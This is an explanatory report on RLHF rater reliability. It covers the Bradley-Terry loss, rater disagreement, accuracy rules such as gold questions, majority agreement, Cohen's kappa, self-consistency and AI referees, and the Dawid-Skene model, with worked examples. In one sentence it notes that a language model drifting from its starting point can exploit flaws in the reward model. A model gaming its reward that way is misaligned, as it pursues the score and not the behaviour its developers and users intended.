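# How redefining rater accuracy changes reliability-weighted human feedback

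## How human comparisons become a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for good behavior but most people can recognize it. The judgments are usually comparisons, because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Researchers call the people who make them annotators, labelers, workers or teachers; this report uses "rater" for all of them.

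Raters differ in skill, care and outlook, so some versions of RLHF give more influence to raters with better track records. Measuring a track record requires a rule for which judgments count as accurate. The rule's possible effects depend on how individual choices are used to train the model.

### The pipeline

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the clip that looked better. One network learned to predict their choices, while another learned to act in ways that increased the predicted approval. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

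OpenAI later applied the same scheme to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the result, InstructGPT, and most later pipelines resemble it. Training starts from a model that has already learned from a large body of text and from human-written examples of good answers. The model produces several responses to a prompt, and a rater judges which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point, because a model that drifts far can exploit flaws in the reward model. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training set contained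 about 33,000 prompts.

When several raters judge the same pair, developers aggregate the judgments, for instance by majority rule, before training the reward model on them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this as a separate step.

Turning human comparisons into training data discards a good deal of information. Interfaces often let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers commonly reduce the graded answer to a binary one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The "chosen" response may also be incorrect, since the rater only has to prefer it to the alternative shown. It is hard to say how closely the newest commercial models follow this pattern, because the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in their training is not public.

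### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The difference is also the log-odds of the choice, that is, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

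Fitting the reward model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 1.5 and B 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The strength of the correction equals the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome, which is 0.27 when the rater picks A and 0.73 when the rater picks B. Choosing B therefore produces a correction about 2.7 times as strong as choosing A, whether the rater had a good reason for choosing B or clicked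 it by mistake.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. A language model that maximizes reward minus the drift penalty already encodes that reward. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the model's probability for it to the starting model's. Substituting this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the prompt term and gives the DPO loss. The learned objective is what training ends up rewarding, whether it is represented by a reward model or implicit in a DPO-trained model.

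### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree about which response is better. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. These figures combine at least four different things.

The simplest errors are slips, as when a tired rater misreads a response or one who is paid by the task clicks at random to finish sooner. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. They reasoned that people keep making some errors even when one option is far better, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula alone predicts almost none. Relatedly, a rater may have no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine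 Preferences*, borrow the survey researchers' term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives only because the form requires one, for instance about a generic greeting.

Raters who lack relevant knowledge make errors even when they read carefully. Anthropic did not expect its raters to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a regression of overall quality scores on ten types of error, in which factual errors and inconsistencies carried much less weight than refusals to answer. Raters also found it hard to judge factual accuracy separately from their general impression, so they could attribute errors to a response because they disliked it.

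Raters may also interpret the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Anthropic largely left its raters to define the word for themselves. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions but changed them between stages. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a choice that followed the earlier instructions could count as a mistake under the later ones. Prompts can be unclear as well. When asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server in prose and another displayed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request.

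Finally, raters who understand the question the same way can want different things. Some think a model should refuse to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government, while others see a harmless creative request. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more everyday example of a detailed answer that suits one user but seems too long to another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tried to measure how much each kind contributes. They used two datasets in which several raters had judged every pair. After setting aside cases where everyone was close to indifferent, they found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then assigned causes to samples by hand, often more than one per case.

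| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. The percentages are rough, since the samples were small and the researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was just under 0.6). However, the percentages would have to be far off for error to be the main cause of disagreement.

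The kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. Random slips tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but gaps in knowledge that most raters share do not, and exposing them takes someone better informed. Clearer instructions can settle differences of interpretation, but nothing in the data can settle differences of values. All of these appear in the record only as one rater choosing differently from another. Asking a rater the same question twice helps to find slips and non-attitudes but, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, it does not identify a rater who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative".

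### Pooling

Standard training does not distinguish these cases. The rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the prompt and the response but not on the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as an assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism. Anthropic's 2022 team treated every comparison it kept as binary and gave each one equal weight. The 2017 work applied the same 10% error rate to every rater.

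If three of five raters prefer A to B and each vote enters the loss separately, the loss on this pair is lowest when the model predicts a 60% chance for A. This corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developers take the majority vote first, only the label "A is better" remains, and the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, criticize existing methods for treating a narrow majority like a unanimous vote in this way.

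Keeping the separate votes helps less than the arithmetic suggests, because a real reward model has to fit all its pairs at once with shared parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on every individual label, the models still scored one response above the other by about as much on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

### Where a track record can enter

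Developers who want to distinguish between raters need an accuracy rule, which turns a rater's past judgments into a reliability score by checking them against a reference label. The reference label can be an expert's label, the majority vote or a model's estimate. A reliability weight is the influence that a rater, or a single comparison, receives based on these scores. A rater's track record can make a difference at four places in the pipeline.

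The bluntest way to use a measure of rater reliability is to exclude raters who score poorly on it. OpenAI screened candidates for InstructGPT partly by how often their rankings and their flags on sensitive text agreed with its own researchers' labels, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement. It then weighted everyone who passed equally. A separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed among themselves slightly more often than the screened team did (77.3% against 72.6%), so a test of mutual agreement might well have picked different people. Anthropic selected raters mainly by the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than by either kind of agreement, on the conjecture that people who write well also judge well.

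A rater's track record can also determine how much their vote counts before a label is fixed. In a three-to-two split, the two may prevail if their records are much better. Huang and colleagues jointly estimate each rater's error pattern and the most probable preference for each pair, then train on that preference instead of the majority's. The data used to train the reward model or language model doesn't show that the vote was close, or that the majority chose the other response.

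Weighting the terms of the training loss leaves the label alone and changes how much it counts:

loss = −w · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With w = 0.5, the comparison has half its usual effect on the rewards. The weight can apply to a rater or to a pair. Huang and colleagues weight pairs, and after fixing the labels, they give more weight to those on which the more reliable raters agree.

The remaining option is to put a reliability parameter inside the likelihood, the formula for how probable each choice is. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use

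P(rater s prefers A to B) = σ(β_s · (r(A) − r(B))),

where β_s is a number between −1 and 1 that belongs to rater s. At 1 the rater follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, at 0 the choices are coin flips, and at −1 they systematically run against the rewards. For the pair with a reward difference of 1, a rater with β_s = 0.5 should choose A 62% of the time instead of 73%. A negative value turns the rater's vote for A into evidence for B, which no positive weight on the loss can do. The method estimates rewards and reliabilities together from the comparisons, so it needs no gold questions (items with known reference labels, mixed into the work to test raters). It still has an accuracy rule. A rater counts as reliable to the extent that the choices fit the rewards that the pooled comparisons support.

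The appropriate rule depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgments to new cases, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Checking answers against the designers' labels makes sense for raters in the first role, but it makes little sense for raters in the third if the people they represent disagree with the designers or with each other.

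Suppose a rater agrees with a company's researchers on 80 of 100 comparisons and with the majority of other raters on 55. That makes the rater one of the better ones on the project if accuracy means agreeing with the researchers, but one of the worst if it means agreeing with the majority. What happens to the trained model if the definition of accuracy changes but every judgment stays the same?

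## Rules for scoring a rater's accuracy

A new accuracy rule affects the model through the raters' scores. Suppose five raters judge the same eight pairs of responses, entering 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. An expert prefers the first response in all eight pairs.

| Rater | Answers | Matches with the expert | Matches with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11111000 | 5 | 8 |
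| Q | 11110000 | 4 | 7 |
| R | 11101000 | 4 | 7 |
| S | 11011111 | 7 | 4 |
| T | 01111110 | 6 | 5 |

The majority vote is 11111000, identical to P's answers. P, Q and R are therefore the best raters if accuracy means agreeing with the majority, but the same judgments make them the worst if it means agreeing with the expert.

The expert and the majority agree on the first five comparisons, where P gets all five right and each of the other raters gets four. The reversal comes entirely from the last three comparisons. Perhaps the responses that P, Q and R chose there contain factual errors, which S caught every time and T caught twice. Or perhaps the expert likes long answers, and so do S and T. The table would look the same in both cases, so a developer cannot decide which rule to use from the judgments alone.

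Most projects choose among five rules. Estimating error rates with a statistical model, or scoring forecasts that raters give as probabilities, takes more machinery.

### Expert labels on gold questions

The simplest score is the share of gold questions on which a rater gives the same answer as an expert or a researcher. Any other answer counts as an error, whether it came from carelessness, ignorance or a different taste. The rule is practical because raters can be compared even if no two judged the same ordinary items, and because a mistake that most raters share still lowers their scores.

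Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the questions used to check raters should have nearly certain answers, because a rater's choice on an evenly split question gives no information about effort. The questions should also look like ordinary items, or raters will spot them and answer only those carefully. To find such questions, the researchers ran a reward model over the pairs and kept those with a predicted preference furthest from 50%. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

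They then ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a crowdwork platform, to compare these questions with the kind common in surveys, which tell the rater to select a certain option. Raters who answered every gold question correctly were more accurate on the remaining comparisons than raters who missed at least one. The gap was wider for the realistic questions than for the survey-style ones.

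Gold questions with near-certain answers catch inattentive raters, but they reveal little about who judges well on contested pairs, which are the pairs where a reliability weight can change the outcome. If a developer made gold questions out of the five comparisons on which the expert and the majority agree, P would score 5 out of 5, the other raters would score 4, and the scores would not reflect the dispute over the last three comparisons.

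The test can differ even more from the task. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked crowdworkers whether they would recommend an argument to a friend preparing a speech. The hidden test questions covered only which side the argument supported, so a careful reader could pass without being able to judge an argument's quality. Workers who failed more than 20% of these questions, typically 5% to 10% of the group, had to leave.

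Short tests are also noisy. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Meta's researchers screened raters with ten questions and required more than 85% agreement with their in-house raters. If passing requires nine matches, a rater whose long-run agreement is 80% will pass about 38% of the time, and one whose long-run agreement is 90% will fail about 26% of the time.

Adding gold questions helps less when raters can earn a bonus for passing. A rater who wants the bonus can ease off until the expected score is just above the pass mark, where luck decides the result. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by only a little more than half. If raters did not adapt, it would shrink exponentially.

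### Agreement with the majority

Without an expert, a developer can use the most common answer to each item as its reference label and score each rater by the share of their answers that match. The usual justification is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If five raters err independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time, so it is a better reference than any one of them. Coyne concedes that this reasoning may justify majority labels on matters of fact.

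Ranking raters by agreement with the majority sometimes gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) recruited 30 workers to judge debates between AI models. To avoid using up its hard questions on screening, it removed the quarter who agreed least with the consensus, along with anyone who wrote poor explanations. Ranking the workers by accuracy afterwards gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. Each question had a correct answer, and workers were shown the correct answer after every training question, which probably kept shared misconceptions rare.

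Without those conditions the rule is circular, since the votes being scored also determine the reference label. On the sixth and seventh comparisons in the example, the other four raters split two to two, so P's own vote decided the label and P then got credit for matching it. A larger panel reduces the influence of any one vote, but it doesn't correct errors that most of the panel shares.

It also doesn't help a minority with a different outlook. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) give the example of raters from two countries at war who are asked which side is winning. If most of the pool comes from one country, careful raters from the other will look unreliable.

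### Average pairwise agreement and Cohen's kappa

A rater's answers can also be compared with those of each colleague in turn. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two raters who each choose the first response 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items even if they choose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_a is the share of items on which the two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

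P and Q agree on seven of the eight comparisons, so p_a = 0.875. P answered 1 five times and Q four times, so

p_e = (5/8)(4/8) + (3/8)(4/8) = 0.5, and κ = 0.375/0.5 = 0.75.

A rater's score is their average kappa with the other raters. The scores are 0.35 for P, 0.25 for Q and R, −0.01 for T and −0.23 for S. The rater who most often matched the expert agrees with colleagues less often than chance would predict. Under this rule, an error is any disagreement with colleagues that the raters' labeling habits do not explain.

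Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, used this average to weight each worker's vote, counting only pairs of workers with at least ten items in common. They note that most crowdworkers share items with few others. A careful worker with five such partners, three of them careless, will also score poorly. On their data, the more sophisticated measures did not produce clearly better labels than a simple majority vote.

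Gretz and colleagues were stricter, requiring 50 shared judgments with each of at least five other workers. Average kappa was 0.83 when workers identified which side an argument supported, but only 0.12 when they judged its quality. Both figures come from the same labeling task, so the difference is due more to the question than to the workers. The researchers accept 0.12 as normal for such a subjective judgment. A cutoff suited to the question about sides would have excluded nearly everyone who judged quality.

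Kappa can also be low when raters agree often, if one label is much more common than the other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two raters judging 120 episodes on one criterion agreed on 74% of them, but kappa was only 0.31 because each answered "yes" at least 69% of the time. The expert in the example is an extreme case: always answering 1 produces exactly as much agreement with each rater as chance predicts, so kappa between the expert and any of the five is zero, even for S. With pairwise comparisons, developers can largely avoid this problem by shuffling which response appears first, which brings p_e close to one half.

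Graded ratings also require a choice about how much more a large disagreement counts than a small one. For the same ratings, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.53 if all disagreements count equally, 0.63 if they count in proportion to their size, and 0.74 if they count in proportion to the square of their size. Each rater gave only seven ratings, and changing one would have moved the 0.74 figure by about 0.13.

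Agreement measures are justified on the grounds that people who independently reach the same answer are probably responding to something real. Coyne considers these measures inappropriate when raters represent a varied public, because there is then no reason to expect them to agree.

### Self-consistency

A developer can include the same question twice and count how often a rater gives the same answer. The rater's earlier answer is the reference label, and only contradictions count as errors, so raters are not penalized for unusual opinions. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that raters repeated their answer to duplicated questions 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of human preference scores, and found that they were systematic,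 which they take as a sign that many recorded preferences are not stable.

A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly self-consistent, and so is one who misreads the instructions the same way every time.

The rule can also be unfair to careful raters. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly chooses the better response 73% of the time when the reward difference is 1, and so gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). When the difference is 3, the rater gives the same answer twice 91% of the time. Two raters' scores are comparable only if their repeated pairs had about the same reward differences.

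Dutta and colleagues extended the idea to raters who never see an item twice. Their method, ARTICLE, shows a language model ten comments that a rater has labeled as offensive or not, and has it predict the rater's labels for the rest. If the predictions have a low F1 score, the method treats the rater as inconsistent. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the comments that the rater called offensive and wrongly flags few others.

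With a cutoff of 0.45, the method kept about 70% of the raters in a dataset of 20,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and 55% in a dataset of 2,338 YouTube comments labeled by 726 people.

The researchers also scored the raters with CrowdTruth, an established measure based on agreement with other raters. They compared the two lists of unreliable raters by Jaccard similarity, the number of people on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.40 in the larger dataset, depending on the language model, and 0.16 to 0.20 in the smaller. Two lists that each contain a random half of the raters would have a similarity of about 0.33. Lists from different language models had similarities of 0.60 to 0.68. If CrowdTruth's list also contained about half the raters, the overlap was barely above chance in the larger dataset and below chance in the smaller one,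 where only about 30% of the raters on CrowdTruth's list also counted as inconsistent.

That is good evidence that the choice of rule matters, but weaker evidence that ARTICLE's rule is better. After removing the raters each method flagged, the researchers had a language model predict how Democrats, Republicans and independents would each label comments as a group. The predictions were more accurate with ARTICLE's raters than with CrowdTruth's. For Democrats in the smaller dataset, F1 was 0.62 against 0.45. But the model was Mistral-7B, which had also picked ARTICLE's raters, so its better results with raters whose labels it can predict are unsurprising.

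A rater whose labels are hard to predict may still be consistent. One of the flagged raters called a friendly remark about former students offensive and a basketball comment containing a racial slur inoffensive. The first label is hard to defend, but the second might make sense to someone who read the word as slang between friends, which a small language model may miss. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from inconsistency. The method also needs a fair number of labels per person, since a rater with 20 comments leaves only ten to test the predictions on.

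### AI models as referees

Reward models and chatbots can also supply reference labels. They are cheap enough to run on every comparison, so scoring a rater requires neither gold questions nor other raters who judged the same items. A rater's label counts as an error if the model, or most of a panel of models, ranks the other response higher.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models from near the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, to score the responses in Anthropic's published comparisons. For each comparison, they counted how many of the eight models scored the human's chosen response higher.

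| Reward models agreeing with the human | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

More than a quarter of the human labels conflicted with the majority vote of the panel of reward models. To find out why, three people judged 40 comparisons from each of the four groups again, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". They often sided with the panel when it had unanimously rejected the original label. In one such case, a user wanted date ideas other than board games, and the original rater had preferred the response that suggested board games.

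Only 64% of the labels that both the panel and the new raters rejected were plain mistakes. The rest involved differences in taste or criteria, or two bad responses. In the harmlessness data, the new raters often chose "both are bad" where the panel was split. Neither the original raters nor the reward models had this option, so they had to choose one response based on some minor difference.

Yeh and colleagues graded labels rather than raters, but averaging the grades of a rater's labels would give that rater a reliability score. The score would depend heavily on which kind of labels the rater was assigned. The panel's majority rejects 39% of the harmlessness labels and 21% of the helpfulness labels, so a rater who worked only on harmlessness would look much less reliable than an equally careful rater who worked only on helpfulness. Unanimous rejection is a reasonable cue to have a person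 recheck a label, which is one of the uses the researchers recommend.

Reward models also learn their preferences, often from other raters or GPT-4, so a rater's agreement with a reward model is partly agreement with those sources. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check open preference datasets and found that the model often disagreed with GPT-4's ratings in one dataset and with averaged human ratings in another. The researchers treat the disputed pairs as potentially mislabeled, but the reward model might equally be wrong about them.

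*Elephant in the Room* (2024) tested the accuracy of reward models on a cleaned version of Anthropic's data. Beaver-7B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 66%. But the cleaning relied partly on GPT-4, so an AI model helped decide what counted as correct for the others. Better models will make fewer factual mistakes, but they have no special authority on whether users want a longer answer.

### How developers have screened raters

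Published screening tests mostly measure agreement with the developer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes OpenAI's 2022 test for InstructGPT, which had other criteria besides the 75% agreement cutoffs. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7 for quality, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. The researchers made the final choice subjectively. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic chose to spot-check workers' writing because this was simpler, and discovered the 63% agreement with its researchers only afterwards.

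Meta set stricter requirements for its *Llama 2* (2023) raters. Candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test, and with its team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. A candidate with well-considered preferences that differed from the team's would have failed.

For the safety dataset *BeaverTails* (2023), researchers accepted a batch of labels only if agreement in the inspected sample reached 90%. They and the raters at first disagreed over what makes a response harmless, for instance whether it has to be correct. Agreement rose by about 15% after the researchers revised their overly simple criteria. The raters may have changed some answers because the definition was clearer, but at least part of the earlier "error" was disagreement about the rule.

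NVIDIA used agreement among raters to decide which ratings to keep in its HelpSteer2 dataset. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team kept the three ratings that were closest together. The vendor also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. In total, about half of the annotations were left out. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71, and then to 0.79 after the team dropped the responses that raters still disagreed on.

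Clearer guidelines account for some of that increase, and dropping dissenting ratings accounts for some of the rest. If five people rate a response 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4, the procedure keeps only the three 4s, so agreement is perfect even if the two 1s were reasonable. Wang and colleagues recognize that ratings can differ because of taste, and chose a lenient final threshold for that reason. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement in the same dataset to length and format, so the procedure probably removed some legitimate preferences along with the mistakes.

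Recent projects combine several rules. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students labeled the comparisons, and the team discarded 15% of the samples because the students could not agree. This treats disagreement as a fault in the item and does not count it against the rater. The 2026 drug-discovery study checked self-consistency first, then agreement between raters. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the two raters initially agreed on 65% of episodes on the disputed criterion. After they met once to discuss what it meant and relabeled all the episodes on that criterion alone, agreement rose to the 74% mentioned above.

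The largest developers now disclose much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. From GPT-4 onward, OpenAI's documents contained nothing about how raters were selected. Anthropic's mentioned outside platforms that engage and manage the workers, and Google's contained no information on how people who compare responses were trained or screened.

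Lambert's *Preference Data* describes how a vendor delivers human preference data in weekly batches. The first weeks serve to calibrate the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality. Someone applies an accuracy rule when deciding what to discard, but as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

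## The Dawid-Skene model: estimating answers and error rates together

All five rules in the previous section need something to check a rater's answer against, which medical records often lack. Several clinicians may record different answers for the same patient, and nobody can find out later who was right. An analyst could count each clinician's errors if the right answers were known, or work out the most probable answers from the error rates, but the records contain neither.

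Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the correct answers and each rater's error rates together, using only the ratings. In their data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyze in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. All five worked from the same completed forms, and one went through them three times, several weeks apart. Crowdsourcing researchers later adopted the method for labels from paid online workers, and Huang and colleagues' procedure for fixing preference labels follows the same idea.

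### Hidden labels and confusion matrices

The model assumes that every item i has one true label, z_i, which is latent, meaning that nobody observes it. A share π_k of all items has the true label k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j answers l when the true label is k. A perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

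A table holds more information than a single accuracy. Suppose a rater picks the first response 95% of the time when it is better, and 50% of the time when the second is better. The rater's accuracy is 72.5% if both cases are equally common, but a vote for the second response is much stronger evidence than a vote for the first. A vote for the second is ten times as probable when that response is better as when it is worse (0.50 against 0.05), while the ratio for a vote for the first is only 1.9 (0.95 against 0.50). *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the limiting case, a rater who picks one label 90% of the time whatever the true label is. Votes from such a rater cancel out of the calculation.

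If y_ij is the label that rater j gave to item i, the likelihood of all the labels is

P(labels) = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij).

The product over j is the probability of one item's votes if its true label is k. The sum runs over the possible true labels because the true label is unknown, and the product over i combines the items. Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their answers are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know the true label, one rater's answer doesn't help you predict another's.

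### Expectation-maximization

No simple formula gives the values of π and θ that maximize the likelihood. Expectation-maximization (EM) finds them by alternating between two steps, each easy given the other's result. It starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote or the share of votes for each label.

The maximization step (M-step) treats the current label probabilities as correct and counts each rater's errors against them. If q_i(k) is the current probability that item i has the true label k, then

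θ_j(k, l) = Σ_(i: y_ij = l) q_i(k) / Σ_i q_i(k), and π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k),

where N is the number of items and the sums for θ_j cover only the items that rater j labeled. The counts can be fractions. If an item has an 80% chance of being a 1, a rater who answered 1 gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error.

The expectation step (E-step) then treats the error rates as correct and uses Bayes' rule to recompute the label probabilities:

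q_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij).

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". However, it may stop at a local maximum, where no small change can improve the solution even though a better one exists elsewhere.

### The five raters again

The answers of P, Q, R, S and T from the previous section show how much the result depends on the first guess. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each rater a single accuracy a instead of a full table, and we treat 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any answers. Add-one smoothing adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary error to each rater's record, so a rater who matches m of the eight labels has an estimated accuracy of (m + 1)/10.

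The E-step then reduces to a sum in which a vote for 1 adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds that the true label is 1, and a vote for 0 subtracts the same amount. In comparison 6, S and T answered 1 and the others answered 0.

| Rater | Vote | Accuracy, majority start | Log-odds | Accuracy, expert start | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.9 | −2.20 | 0.6 | −0.41 |
| Q | 0 | 0.8 | −1.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
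| R | 0 | 0.8 | −1.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | +1.39 |
| T | 1 | 0.6 | +0.41 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| Sum | | | −4.56 | | +1.83 |
| Chance that the label is 1 | | | 1% | | 86% |

Both halves of the table use the same votes. In comparison 8, S disagrees with the other four raters, and the chance that S is right is less than 0.5% from the majority start and 53% from the expert start.

Further rounds from the majority start never change the most probable labels. From the expert start, however, the estimated accuracies of P, Q and R fall below one half, and by about the tenth round the most probable labels are 00000111, the exact reverse of the majority vote. These estimates imply that P, Q and R reliably pick the worse response. The second response even wins comparison 2, where all five raters and the expert chose the first.

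Eight comparisons are far too few for this method, but more data would not solve the underlying problem. With equal priors, the likelihood is unchanged if every 0 and 1 among the true labels is swapped and each accuracy a is replaced with 1 − a, so the same votes fit raters who are usually right and raters who are usually wrong equally well. A developer who wants the expert's judgment to keep shaping the estimates has to hold the expert's labels fixed in every round, not just use them as a starting point.

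### What "truth" means in the model

The likelihood includes only the raters' votes, not the items they judged or the question they answered. The "true label" is therefore the hidden variable that best explains the pattern of agreement, and a rater is reliable to the extent that their answers follow it. If most raters respond mainly to length, the hidden variable will be close to "the longer response", regardless of the instructions.

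*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with the ideal case, in which the true labels are available. The best way to combine votes in that case is to count each rater's errors against the true labels and apply Bayes' rule. Dawid-Skene uses the same formula but estimates the error rates with EM. The results differ when the raters' agreement reflects something other than the true labels.

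The hidden variable need not match the majority on every item, though. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three raters choose category 1, yet the model gives it a probability of only 11%. Category 1 is rare (20% of items), and the dissenting rater is accurate enough that this one vote multiplies the odds against category 1 by 8. The two votes for it together multiply the odds in its favor by only about 4. Letting a few strong raters overrule several weak ones is an advantage over majority voting. But the model judges raters by how well they agreed with its estimated labels on other items, so if its initial estimate of a group's accuracy is wrong, the error can persist.

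### Shared bias and opposing camps

Suppose three raters with an accuracy of 80% all vote for the same response. If they err independently, the odds in its favor are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If they learned the same rule of thumb in the same training session and always answer alike, their three votes are worth only one, and the probability is 80%. The model can't represent this dependence, so it still gives 98%.

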